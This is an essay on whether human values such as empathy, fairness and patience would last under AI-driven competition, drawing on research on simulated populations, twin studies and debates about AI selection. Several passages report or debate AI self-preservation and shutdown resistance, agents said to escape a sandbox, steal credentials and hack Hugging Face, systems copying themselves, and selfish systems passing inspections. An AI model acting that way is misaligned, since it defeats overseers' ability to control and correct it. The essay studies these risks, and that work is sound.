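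Few individuals drifted, yet the population ended up far from the one the team had specified. The share of people with moderate values on both scales fell from 19.8 per cent to between 6.6 and 13 per cent, depending on the model, and several rare combinations became more common. These results are consistent because Atif and colleagues measured drift from each person's first two conversations, and by then most of the departure from the specified values had already happened.

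The low drift figures also slightly understate drift. The final measurement covered a person's whole history, including the first two conversations, and the average person had only about six, so a real change in the last few would be partly hidden.

It's less clear why the population shifted towards survival values. The models may lean that way when they argue, but the topics may also have contributed, since they included unemployment benefits and fair crop prices, and people discussing those naturally talk about security. Atif and colleagues compared the style and content of the conversations with human ones, but not the values, so they can't say how much real people's scores in conversation would have differed from their survey answers.

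The team's best clue to the early failures comes from a smaller test with 82 simulated people. When the team removed details such as nationality, religion and job, leaving only the assigned values, the share who clearly expressed those values rose to 71 per cent for GPT-4o and 68.3 per cent for Gemini. Gemma improved much less, to 39 per cent. The models' assumptions about what retired farmers think, for example, apparently competed with the values assigned to a particular farmer. If companies or governments used such simulations to find out what the public wants, minority and moderate views could lose influence even though nobody had changed their mind.

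### Would competition breed selfish machines?

None of these experiments lets systems with some values multiply faster than systems with others. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition will do so. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection: members of a population vary, their successors resemble them, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because companies build many of them, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

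Hendrycks argues that selection tends to favour selfishness. In one of his examples, a company tells its AI system never to break the law, while a rival tells its own system only to avoid getting caught. The second system has more options, so it will generally do better, and more firms will copy it. He also argues that systems that are hard to switch off will outlast easy ones, so the systems that remain will behave as if they want to survive, whether or not they do.

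In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but reply that dogs do too. For thousands of years, breeders have favoured meek, obedient dogs and kept aggressive ones from breeding, so selection made those dogs less selfish towards people. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they want. At present, people decide which AI systems to copy and which to discard. Boudry and Friederich would expect Hendrycks's result if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision. They add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal machines.

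Hendrycks and his critics agree on the definition of natural selection and the danger of feral AI, but they disagree about whether the people selecting AI systems want docile ones and whether those people can recognise them.

In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios, much as Boudry and Friederich distinguish domestication from ferality. But Müller, Szathmáry and Steels think the boundary is easy to cross. A company may select for docility while the platforms that use its model select for whatever keeps users online, and criminals select for skill at attack. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, by many people with different aims, and that the variety of aims makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish in the same way.

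He is right about the biology, but that may not comfort people who care about human values, because selection by humans can produce value drift without any blind evolution. Breeders who liked flat faces produced pugs that struggle to breathe, an outcome few of them would have chosen on reflection.

The second question is harder for Boudry and Friederich. They consider whether a selfish system might hide its motives from its breeders, and reply that this is circular, because the system would already have to be selfish to do so. But a system doesn't need motives to pass an inspection. Farmers weeding rice paddies by hand pulled up the barnyard grass seedlings that didn't look like rice, which favoured the ones that did.

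A simple model shows how good inspection has to be. In each round, inspectors discard a fraction *c* of selfish systems, and those that get through spread 1 + *s* times as fast as docile ones. The ratio of selfish to docile systems changes each round by a factor of

(1 − *c*)(1 + *s*)

Selfish systems gain ground only if *s*, their advantage in rate of spread over docile systems, is greater than *c*/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of them that inspectors catch. If inspectors catch half, the rest must spread more than twice as fast as docile systems. If inspectors catch a tenth, an advantage of about 11 per cent is enough. The selfish systems that are hardest to detect leave the most copies, so inspectors have to keep improving to maintain their catch rate.

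Boudry and Friederich would say that developers do improve, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers responding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, think this expects too much of developers, who can judge complex systems only by their behavior and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry largely accepts this, but points out that farmers bred animals for millennia without knowing anything about genes. However, a farmer could usually get rid of a dangerous bull after its first attack, while developers might not get a second try after the worst failures of a powerful AI system.

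Müller and colleagues also object that developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might make them harder to control, whereas breeding cows for milk doesn't make cows harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. That example is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board. His argument that intelligence is separate from a drive to dominate is more persuasive. In his view, evolved creatures have fixed drives tied to their own survival, whereas a language model has only narrow goals that depend on context, and does nothing unless prompted.

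In response to *What Does AI Want?*, one reader cites a recent incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated computing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the reader's account, the agents stole credentials and carried on over a weekend without human help. Their behavior didn't result from generations of selection for selfishness, so the incident doesn't directly support Hendrycks's argument. But the reader takes it as evidence that a system can act against people's interests without malice if it is very good at pursuing whatever goal it has.

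A system could also develop self-preservation without evolution, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running. As Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry says in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are related.

Both sides want to stop AI systems from copying themselves in the wild. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which current systems have copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in the target computers. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research on their earlier paper says that human control of AI reproduction must be centralised and complete. Partial control could make things worse, since attempts to delete such systems would favour those best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour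 resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, because computer viruses have been around for decades and defenders have kept up.

### Losing influence while nobody changes

Human values could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. First, people deliberately steer these systems by voting, shopping and protesting. Second, the systems have always depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas, and so have had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If machines can fill these roles more cheaply, the second reason disappears and the first weakens.

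Firms pay attention to what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get their money from work. Suppose wages make up 60 of every 100 units of income. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, but wages fall to a tenth of the total. Workers are better off, since they now earn 100 units instead of 60, but they have gone from being most of the market to a small part of it. A growing share of production would serve the owners of machines, or other machines.

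A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies loses little if its citizens strike or leave school early. If its police and soldiers are machines, it also no longer has to worry that they will refuse an order. Songs and beliefs have so far depended on people to repeat them, which has eliminated many ideas that people can't stand or that quickly kill the people who hold them. Machines that write, recommend and discuss ideas with each other could keep ideas in circulation that benefit nobody.

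Kulveit and colleagues worry that all of these systems would change at once, making it harder to use one to correct another, for example by electing a government that taxes AI companies and shares out the money. Companies with most of the income can influence laws and public opinion, and a government that insists on keeping people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. This outcome could occur even if nobody wants it and people care about freedom and family as much as they did before.

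People can lose their economic usefulness and keep their influence. Pensioners do little paid work and still have great political power in most democracies, because they vote, own property and have the sympathy of younger people who expect to grow old. People could own shares in the machines, and honest AI advisers could warn them about laws that would take away their control. But pensioners rely on courts and governments run by other humans, most of whom care about their own parents. Nobody knows whether rights to vote and own property would hold if hardly any of the people they protected were needed for anything.

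Countries that live off oil offer a rough comparison, since their governments can also get rich without much help from their citizens. Many are autocracies whose rulers feel little need to consult the public. Norway already had strong courts, free elections and powerful trade unions when it found its first large offshore field in 1969, and it has remained a democracy and saves much of the oil money for future generations. This suggests that people would do better to secure their influence over AI while their work is still needed.

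## Would empathy and the attraction to faces survive?

If people keep their influence, the future will depend partly on which of their values last. Empathy and the attraction to faces are useful cases because almost everyone has both from an early age and psychologists have tested both in detail. Empathy could decline because machines might do some of what it evolved to do, and do it better. The pleasure people take in faces could fade because there were fewer faces around.

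### Three parts of empathy

Psychologists often distinguish between sharing another person's feelings (emotional empathy), understanding them (cognitive empathy) and caring about them (empathic concern). A nurse who sees a boy crying over a broken arm might wince or feel upset herself, work out that the X-ray machine frightens him more than the arm hurts, and want him to feel better for his own sake.

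Caring about other people is the only part of empathy that is clearly a value. Understanding what they feel is a skill. Sharing their feelings is a reaction that often leads people to help, though someone who finds another person's pain unbearable may leave instead of helping.

Two brain-imaging studies suggest that a person can have one of these parts without another. Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 offenders with psychopathy videos of one hand hurting or stroking another. Brain areas that respond to a person's own touch and pain reacted less in the offenders than in other men, but most of the difference disappeared when the team asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the videos felt. The offenders seemed able to share feelings but not inclined to. Klimecki and colleagues (2014) trained volunteers to share the suffering of people in distressing films, which made the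 volunteers feel worse. Compassion training then reversed the effect and increased their positive feelings. So people can probably care about someone's pain without being in much pain themselves.

### How much of empathy is inherited?

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, so a simple estimate of a trait's heritability is twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. In *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy*, Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2020) pooled the twin studies and estimated that sharing others' emotions is 48.3 per cent heritable (41.3 to 50.6) and understanding them 26.9 per cent (18.1 to 35.8). On tests of understanding, as opposed to questionnaires, the home that twins grew up in accounted for another 11.9 per cent of the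 variation.

Selection would therefore change sharing faster than understanding. If the parents of the next generation were half a standard deviation below average in both, their children would be about 0.24 standard deviations lower in sharing but only 0.13 lower in understanding. Abramson and colleagues don't give a separate figure for caring, the part that matters most, so it is harder to say how quickly selection would change it.

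Estimates of how heritable the understanding of emotions is vary a lot with age and method. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, tested 344 seven-year-old twins on reading emotions from faces and voices and found no sign of heritability. But an earlier study of ten-year-olds, cited in *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children's affective knowledge*, found that recognising facial expressions was substantially heritable.

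Parents couldn't do much with these genetic influences at present. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* reports a search through the DNA of 46,861 customers of the testing company 23andMe. No single variant passed the threshold for statistical significance, and common variants together explained about 11 per cent of the differences in questionnaire scores. It also reports a genetic correlation of −0.27 between these scores and autism, so parents who screened embryos to reduce the chance of autism might unintentionally raise their children's empathy scores slightly. It is less clear whether the children would care more about other people, because the questionnaire measures both recognising other people's feelings and responding to them.

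### Thirty years down, ten years up

Empathy scores can change much faster than genes do. In *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* (2011), the psychologist Sara Konrath and her colleagues combined 72 samples of American students, 13,737 people in all, who had filled in the same questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. Empathic concern fell the most, followed by perspective taking, the habit of trying to see things from another person's side. Much of the fall came after 2000. Personal distress, meaning how upset people get in tense situations, didn't change.

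News reports said that students had become 40 per cent less empathic. *Psycho kids today*, a post on the blog Language Log, found from the plotted scores that empathic concern fell from about 3.9 to 3.5, or roughly 10 per cent.

The trend then reversed. Konrath, Breithaupt and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018*, found that empathic concern and perspective taking had risen since 2009, nearly to the levels of the 1970s. Two nationally representative surveys of young Americans showed similar rises. But a much smaller study of 178 people, Vitaglione and Van Allen's *Is Trait Empathy Still Declining in American College Students?* (2024), found that a measure of cognitive empathy, or understanding others, had kept falling while a measure of emotional empathy had recovered.

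Chinese students' empathy scores fell between 2009 and 2019, while American students' scores were rising. *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization* treats the fall as a possible sign of moral decline and points to growing acceptance of competition for wealth. But if markets were the main cause, it would be odd for American scores to recover in the same decade.

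All of these studies asked students to describe themselves, so some of the change may be in how caring they wanted to seem. Even if all of the change was real, American students recovered quickly, presumably because they still had the capacity for empathy when circumstances improved. A population that had lost that capacity through genetic selection or editing might not recover in the same way.

### Is sympathy a side effect of prediction?

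The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* suggests how sympathy might have begun by accident. Our ancestors needed to predict which companions would help them and which would betray them. Brains are too complicated to predict from first principles, but each ancestor had a brain that worked much like everyone else's. Evolution could therefore build a mode in which the brain took on another person's wants and beliefs and otherwise ran as usual. That mode was never fully separate from the person's own feelings, so people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. Natural selection may later have used the same machinery to give people a concept of themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a decent guess and say the real history is probably more complicated.

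A network in training doesn't have this shortcut, because it doesn't start with a humanlike brain to model people with. It has no toes, so it can't learn that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own, and it can't predict what people will find funny by checking what amuses it. It has to learn about people as something unlike itself. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Sympathetic Minds* makes the related argument that a mind could model human feelings accurately without those feelings affecting what it wanted.

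People born unable to feel pain offer a partial test of how much prediction depends on shared experience. Danziger and colleagues (2006) studied a dozen such patients, who judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did. But when they watched someone get hurt without seeing or hearing the person's reaction, they tended to underestimate the pain, especially if they scored low on emotional empathy. So people can understand much about a feeling they have never had, though having had it helps when there are few other clues. A machine that had read millions of accounts of pain would have many more clues than these patients did.

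Language models complicate the argument, because imitating how people think may be a good way to predict what they write. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on how AI might learn what people want, describes a model at this stage as a simulator of the processes that produce human text. Such a model might develop something closer to the human shortcut than the robot arm comparison suggests, though it wouldn't necessarily care about anyone.

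The simulation argument casts doubt mainly on whether sharing would survive. Understanding is at little risk, because a better predictor would improve it. Caring is at risk only if it needs sharing to persist, and the best evidence on that comes from studies of painkillers.

### Can a painkiller make people less kind?

If people use their own pain system to feel for others, a drug that dulls their pain should also dull their empathy. Psychologists at Ohio State University tested this in two experiments, published in 2016. They gave students either 1,000 mg of acetaminophen (paracetamol) or a placebo, waited an hour, and asked them to read about people who had, for example, caught their fingers in a door or lost their father.

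In the first experiment, with 80 students, those on the drug reported less personal distress about physical injuries than those on the placebo, averaging 2.15 on a five-point scale compared with 2.75. In the second, with 114 students, distress was again lower on the drug (2.42 compared with 2.94), and so were sympathy and compassion for the injured people (1.68 compared with 2.00). Students on the drug also felt less sympathy for someone who appeared to be shut out of a computer ball game by two other players, though all the players were simulated.

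Across both experiments, the drug reduced sharing by 0.47 standard deviations, caring by 0.45 and understanding (how much pain the students thought the other person felt) by 0.23. This is roughly what the simulation argument predicts if sharing supports caring. But the uncertainty ranges for the three figures overlap, and in the second experiment the drug had no effect on how much pain students saw in the stories.

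The researchers also gave the students bursts of loud noise. Students on the drug found the noise less unpleasant, which statistically accounted for their weaker sympathy for someone else hearing it, but not for their weaker response to the stories or the ball game. The drug may have reduced those responses by dulling emotion in general. The same team's later paper, *A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019), fits that explanation. It reports that acetaminophen also reduced students' pleasure at good news, such as a stranger's marriage proposal being accepted. These were the same 114 students, so the result isn't an independent replication, and about 62 per cent of them had correctly guessed whether they had taken the drug.

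Independent results are weaker. In *The Effect of Acetaminophen on Cognitive and Emotional Pain Empathy*, Vojcek, Robbins and colleagues (2025) gave 127 people either the same dose of acetaminophen or sugar and showed them pictures of hands and feet in painful situations. The drug had no significant overall effect on emotional or cognitive empathy. Men who took it saw less pain in the pictures, but this result came from a later analysis by sex and concerns cognitive empathy, which the drug affected least in the first experiments.

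In *A pill as a quick solution*, Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 940 people, mostly young adults in Austria and Germany, and found no link between how often they took painkillers and how empathic or helpful they were. People who were more inclined to take a pill reported slightly less concern for others, but the correlation was only −0.12 and could have many causes. The survey also couldn't rule out an effect that lasts a few hours, since the average participant took paracetamol about once every five weeks.

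The better evidence for a shared system comes from studies of sham painkillers, which Banwinkler and colleagues also review. Volunteers who believed they had taken a strong painkiller felt less pain themselves and less empathy for others in pain. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks the brain's own opioids, raised both again. In another experiment, volunteers who had taken a sham painkiller were less willing to make a physical effort to save someone else from a painful shock.

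An employer who edited an emulated nurse so that patients' pain no longer upset her might therefore also make her less kind. Klimecki's work on compassion training suggests that the employer could avoid this, but only by taking care to preserve her kindness, which might not show in her work for some time.

### When does caring pay?

Empathy also helps people choose partners. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can be useful because they commit people to acting against their immediate interests. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating you makes a good business partner, if you can tell that they would feel that way.

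A small model shows how good people have to be at telling. Suppose helping a partner costs *c* and is worth *b* to the partner, where *b* is larger than *c*. A share *p* of minds care about others and help, while the rest accept help and never give it. Minds meet in pairs at random. When a caring mind meets an uncaring one, it notices and refuses to deal with probability *q*, and both get nothing. A caring mind gets on average

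*p*(*b* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*c*

and an uncaring mind gets *p*(1 − *q*)*b*. Caring minds do better if

*q* > *c* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

If help gives the recipient three times what the helper gives up, and 90 per cent of minds care, the caring minds need to spot only 36 per cent of the uncaring ones to do as well as them. They need to spot 50 per cent if half of minds care, and 83 per cent if only a tenth do. Caring minds do well where they are common but have trouble recovering once they are rare, because most minds they meet are trying to exploit them.

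This protects reliable helping, whatever the reason. A mind that helped only because a contract forced it to would be just as good a partner wherever the contract applied. Caring is still an advantage in work that nobody can fully specify or check, such as looking after a small child. If machines become much better at monitoring each other, less of that work will remain.

Understanding other people's feelings is useful to almost everyone, including cheats, because it helps them sell, persuade, teach and deceive. Sharing those feelings is useful to others mainly as evidence of caring, since tears and blushes are hard to fake. Bostrom's auditors could inspect a mind directly, so they wouldn't need this evidence.

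Losing some of our empathy and attraction to faces might not be bad. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing other people's feelings is a poor guide to morality, because we do it most readily with those who are nearby, attractive or like ourselves. He prefers a more detached compassion combined with reasoning. Minds that cared about strangers without having to picture their faces might treat distant people better than we do, but Bloom's argument gives no reason to think that losing the caring itself would be harmless.

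### How babies come to like faces

Newborns are drawn to faces before they have had much chance to learn about them. Johnson and colleagues (1991) slowly moved head-shaped boards in front of babies less than an hour old. The babies' eyes followed a board with a simple drawing of a face further than a blank board or one with the same features scrambled. This preference declined during the second month of life.

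To explain this, Morton and Johnson (1991) proposed two processes. A simple inborn circuit, which they called Conspec, makes babies turn towards anything arranged like a face. A separate learning system, Conlern, then uses what the babies look at to learn what faces are like and which face belongs to whom. On this account, the innate detector needs very little information about faces, as long as it points the learning system towards them. Work on chicks had suggested a similar division. Newly hatched chicks tend to approach things with the head and neck of a hen. Damage to one part of the brain leaves this tendency intact but stops the chicks learning to follow a particular object.

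Later research suggests that the human face detector may be cruder still. Turati and colleagues (2002) found that newborns prefer patterns with more in the top half than the bottom, even when these don't look much like faces. A baby with this preference will still look at a lot of faces in an ordinary home.

Experiments on monkeys raised without seeing faces have had conflicting results. Sugita (2008) raised macaques for 6 to 24 months with masked carers, so they never saw a face. When he then showed them photographs, they preferred both human and monkey faces to other objects, and could tell individuals of either species apart. He next let each monkey see faces of only one species for a month. The monkeys became good at telling members of that species apart but had great difficulty with the other.

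Arcaro and colleagues (2017) also raised three macaques without letting them see faces, but these animals didn't look at faces more than at other things. They often looked at hands, which they had seen a lot of. They didn't develop the patches of visual cortex that normally respond to faces, although they had patches for other categories.

The difference may come from how the teams tested the monkeys or from how long an inborn preference for faces lasts in an animal that sees none. With so few animals, it is hard to tell. But experience had a large effect in both experiments. Sugita's monkeys learned which faces to tell apart, and Arcaro's appear to have learned to be interested in something other than faces.

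### Recognising faces and wanting to look at them

People vary widely in how well they recognise faces, and most of this variation seems to be genetic. Wilmer and colleagues (2010) gave twins a test of memory for faces. Scores correlated at 0.70 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, so heritability is probably close to 0.70. Doubling the difference between the two correlations, the usual simple estimate, gives 0.82, but heritability can't exceed the correlation between identical twins. Scores correlated only weakly with memory for words or abstract art, so the test measured a fairly specific ability.

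None of this shows that the newborn detector is inborn, because heritability measures only differences between people. If everyone were born with the same detector, its heritability would be zero.

Constantino and colleagues (2017) came closer to measuring the attraction to faces, rather than the skill, by recording where toddlers looked in videos of people. The share of time spent looking at the eyes correlated at 0.91 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins. If this interest lasts into adulthood, parents who selected children for some other trait could unintentionally change it, as in the example of diligence and playfulness.

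### Why genes might need a face detector

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, are interested in babies because a similar problem arises in evolution. A gene that made parents want their children to flourish would be useful, but a person's idea of flourishing is a pattern of brain connections that forms through years of experience, and a gene can't specify in advance where that pattern will be. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes therefore can't directly make us care about such learned ideas. They have to work through simpler things, such as a taste for sugar or a reaction to certain sights and sounds, and the rest has to be learned.

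Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, has tried to work out how this could produce social instincts. In his view, much of the brain learns from scratch, while inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem reward or punish the parts that learn. An inborn circuit might respond to a face, a voice or the sound of footsteps. Each time it does, the rest of the brain is probably thinking about a person, so another circuit can learn to recognise that kind of thought. With enough practice, it responds even when nobody is there, such as when someone remembers a friend. Thinking about the friend can then trigger inborn reactions that once depended on seeing her, which gives the brain a way to reward concern for absent people.

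This would explain why a crude detector could matter so much. It might help give a mind its first examples of what a person is, and so influence whom that mind later cares about. The account is still speculative, and nobody has traced the whole circuit in a human brain.

One weakness of Turner's argument is that learned ideas don't always form in unpredictable places. The cortical patches that respond to faces appear in roughly the same position in most people, so genes might be able to target them. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that the position is consistent because babies tend to look straight at faces, and the layout of the visual system, which is present at birth, sends whatever is at the centre of their gaze to a particular part of the cortex. Ideas such as justice or flourishing are much less likely to have a fixed location, so the argument is strongest for the abstract values that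 people most want to preserve.

AI developers have one advantage over genes, which is that they can examine a network after it has learned something. Until they can do this reliably, they, like genes, depend on cues that are easy to measure, such as whether a user rated an answer highly.

### Removing, fooling and starving the detector

If Morton and Johnson are right, removing the face detector from an adult would change little, because the detector matters mainly during development and the learning system has had decades to take over. Even people who can't recognise any faces because of a brain injury can still recognise their families by voice and love them.

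Capgras delusion shows how the connection between a face and the feelings it usually produces can fail. A person with the delusion recognises his wife's face but insists that she is an impostor. Ellis and colleagues (1997) found that such patients lack the usual bodily response to familiar faces. One patient described by the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran thought his parents were impostors when he saw them but accepted them as real on the telephone. He apparently still loved his parents but no longer believed he was looking at them. An emulation with a similar fault could keep its values and still neglect everyone it used to care for.

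Removing the detector before a mind has learned anything might do far more damage. The mind might still learn about people if they fed it, talked to it and played with it. But it could also become attached to whatever else was rewarding or easy to notice, as Arcaro's monkeys did with hands. If a designer left the detector out of an artificial child to save effort, they wouldn't know which value was lost until the child had grown up.

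A detector can also stay in place but respond to the wrong thing. Beavers build when they hear running water, and the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson found that they would pile sticks against a loudspeaker playing the sound. People feel some warmth towards dolls and cartoon animals, though they usually don't mistake them for anyone real. Chatbots with friendly faces may be harder to resist because they also reply. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* argues that human moral instincts evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, and that extending moral concern to AI systems is a mistake that could lead people to lose control of the future. This assumes that no AI system has experiences that matter morally, which is controversial. Whether or not it is right, companies can design a face to win sympathy, and that sympathy will then be better evidence about the design than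 about the system behind it.

A powerful mind whose goals depended on a detector would be more dangerous. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that intelligent machines could learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and gestures, and to value it. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent system trained this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. A human baby starts with an equally crude cue, but it soon learns that a drawing can't feed or comfort it, and it has other needs that only people can meet. A baby is also too weak to reshape the world to trigger the detector, which is partly why the detector is safe.

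The remaining possibility is that the face detector survives but has no faces to detect. Minds that live on computers might exchange data directly and have no faces unless they chose to display them. Early visual deprivation can have lasting effects on face perception. Le Grand and colleagues (2001) tested people born with dense cataracts that surgeons had removed when they were two to six months old. At least nine years after surgery, they still had trouble telling faces apart by the spacing of their features.

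People who have been blind from birth form friendships and families like anyone else, so caring about others doesn't require seeing their faces. Their brains also keep some specialisation for faces. Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) found that when blind people felt 3D-printed faces, they used much the same area of cortex that sighted people use to see faces. Hearing and touch can therefore largely replace the sight of faces, provided that a mind has these senses and other people are there to speak to it and hold it.

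### Comparing the two

Empathy and the attraction to faces differ in what might replace them and in what might keep them going.

| | What could replace it or make it unnecessary | What could keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing feelings | Better ways to predict others | Its role in caring, if caring depends on it |
| Understanding feelings | Very little | Usefulness to almost any mind that deals with others |
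| Caring about others | Contracts and close monitoring | Work that nobody can fully check, and partners who refuse to deal with uncaring minds |
| Attraction to faces | Life without bodies | Low cost, and inborn interest in newly born children |

If most minds are still those of ordinary humans a few centuries from now, empathy and the attraction to faces should both last. Students' empathy scores suggest that empathy could rise and fall noticeably from decade to decade, but people would keep the capacity for it. Screens and virtual worlds already contain plenty of faces, so people would still have many to look at. Embryo selection could gradually change this outlook. It seems more likely to affect how much people share others' feelings than how well they understand them, because more of the variation in sharing is genetic.

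If brain emulations take over most of the economy, the attraction to faces would probably survive for a long time. Each emulation would start as a copy of an adult who already liked faces, and displaying a virtual face would take very little computing power compared with running a brain. Sharing other people's pain would be more at risk, since an employer might see that distress as a distraction. Caring about others would depend heavily on whom employers copied. A hospital would have reason to copy kind nurses, while a debt collection agency might want people who understood a borrower's fear but weren't troubled by it.

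If AI systems trained from scratch have most of the influence, understanding is almost certain to survive, because customers will pay for it. Nothing in their training requires these systems to enjoy faces, even if they become very good at identifying them. Sharing in the human sense seems unlikely unless imitating people turns out to require it. Caring might or might not survive, depending on whether developers tried to produce it and could distinguish it from an accurate imitation. Judging by the model of partners, it would help to start while caring minds were still in the majority.

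The loss of faces would matter most in a society that still raised new minds from infancy. Adults who already cared about each other could manage without faces, as people do on the telephone. An infant mind would need some other way to discover that there were people around it, and its designers would have to provide one before it began to learn.

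## Which kinds of values are likely to lose influence, and which to gain it?

The forecasts for empathy and faces depended on a few questions, such as whether something cheaper could do the same job and whether an employer would want to remove the trait. These questions also apply to other values, and combining them with the earlier findings on competition and persuasion gives five tests.

### Five tests

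A value is more likely to lose influence if its holders must give something up to keep it. The minds that took a day of rest, for example, copied themselves slightly more slowly because of it. This loss matters much less to holders with savings and few rivals.

A value is also more likely to lose influence if something else can serve the same purpose with less effort. Travellers once depended on strangers to take them in, and many societies treated hospitality as a sacred duty. Travellers can now pay for a hotel, so a family that turns a stranger away no longer leaves him without shelter, though people still enjoy having guests.

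Some values depend on having a body or an inborn way of detecting certain things. A mind that doesn't eat might still like company, but it would have little reason to care about cooking.

Once people can edit minds, a value will last only if it also suits whoever controls the editing. An employer might remove a worker's resentment of long hours but leave her pride in her work intact.

A value is also more likely to gain influence if its holders want to preserve and spread it. Religious people usually want their children to share their faith, while someone who loves chess may be content to play it. Such a value can grow even if its holders make sacrifices for it, as when a missionary gives up two years' wages and makes three converts. *On Evolved Values* cautions that if people get others to wear purple but leave few successors who will go on promoting it, purple will spread for a while and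 then decline. Similarly, the missionary's religion will spread further if her converts also become missionaries.

The importance of each test depends on the setting, so the tests can't be added up into a single score. How much a value disadvantages its holders matters most where competition is fierce, and the wishes of people who try to edit values matter only where editing works.

### Eight values

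The table applies the tests to minds that have to compete for a living and can be edited or copied, except where it mentions present-day people. "Data" means that some measurement supports the verdict, and "argued" means that only reasoning does.

| Value | Costly? | Cheaper substitute? | Needs a body or detector? | Would editors remove it? | Do holders spread it? | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
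| Play | Yes | Partly, for training | Partly | Employers might | Hardly | Loses | Argued |
| Sexual love | Yes | Yes, for reproduction | Largely | Employers might | Hardly, without children | Loses among minds without bodies | Argued |
| Care for one's children | Yes | Copying adults | Partly | Employers might, parents wouldn't | Yes, by example | Lasts among people, loses among copies | Data for people, argued for copies |
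| Status | Often | Partly, for showing ability | No | Probably not | Somewhat | Lasts in new forms | Argued |
| Fairness | Sometimes | Partly, contracts | No | Employers might | Yes, by punishing cheats | Weakens where holders are poor | Some data |
| Patience | At first | No | No | Probably not | Yes | Gains | Data |
| Concern for strangers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Depends on the job | Somewhat | Could go either way | Argued |
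| Wish for descendants | Yes | No | No | Employers might | Yes | Loses now, may gain later | Data for now, argued for later |

Caring for one's children and wanting descendants are distinct values, and behaviour related to them has moved in opposite directions. Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s and have fewer than half as many now. Yet in eleven Western countries, mothers' average time on childcare rose from 54 minutes a day in 1965 to 104 in 2012, and fathers' from 16 to 59 (Dotti Sani and Treas, 2016). Time is an imperfect measure of love, and families are smaller partly because of contraception and the cost of housing. But these figures don't suggest that parents care less about the children they have. Hanson's prediction that the wish for descendants will eventually prevail concerns a much longer period, so today's birth rates can't confirm or refute it.

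The data on fairness come from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites experiments in which players rejected unfair offers less often as the sum grew. Rejecting a fifth of the money costs a player two dollars when the sum is ten dollars, but two hundred when it is a thousand. The paper infers that cooperation should rise with wealth, because a given sum matters less to a richer person. By the same reasoning, an emulation that could barely pay for its hardware would accept terms that a rich person would refuse. It might care about fairness as much as ever but be unable to afford to refuse. The inference is indirect, though, because the experiments varied the stakes rather than the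 players' wealth.

There is better evidence that patience is likely to gain influence. In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Epper and colleagues tested how willing several thousand Danish adults were to wait for a larger payment, then looked up their wealth in official records. The more patient people were persistently richer. Having money also makes waiting easier, so patience may not explain all of the difference.

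The conclusions about play, sexual love and status rest only on argument. Couples often stay devoted to each other long after desire has faded, so love for a partner might continue without the body that first prompted it. Employers benefit from workers' desire for status, because a grander job title costs less than a pay rise. They would therefore have more reason to change what earns workers status than to stop them wanting it.

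### Would selection make the future more altruistic?

In 2013 Paul Christiano, who later became known for his AI alignment research, argued that the future will probably be much more altruistic than the present. Many people assume instead that competition favours selfishness and that a more competitive future will be less kind.

Like Shulman, he starts from the claim that minds with different goals would compete equally hard if they all planned far enough ahead. A woman who wanted to fill the universe with happy people would expand as fast as a rival who wanted to fill it with copies of himself, or she would organise others to stop him.

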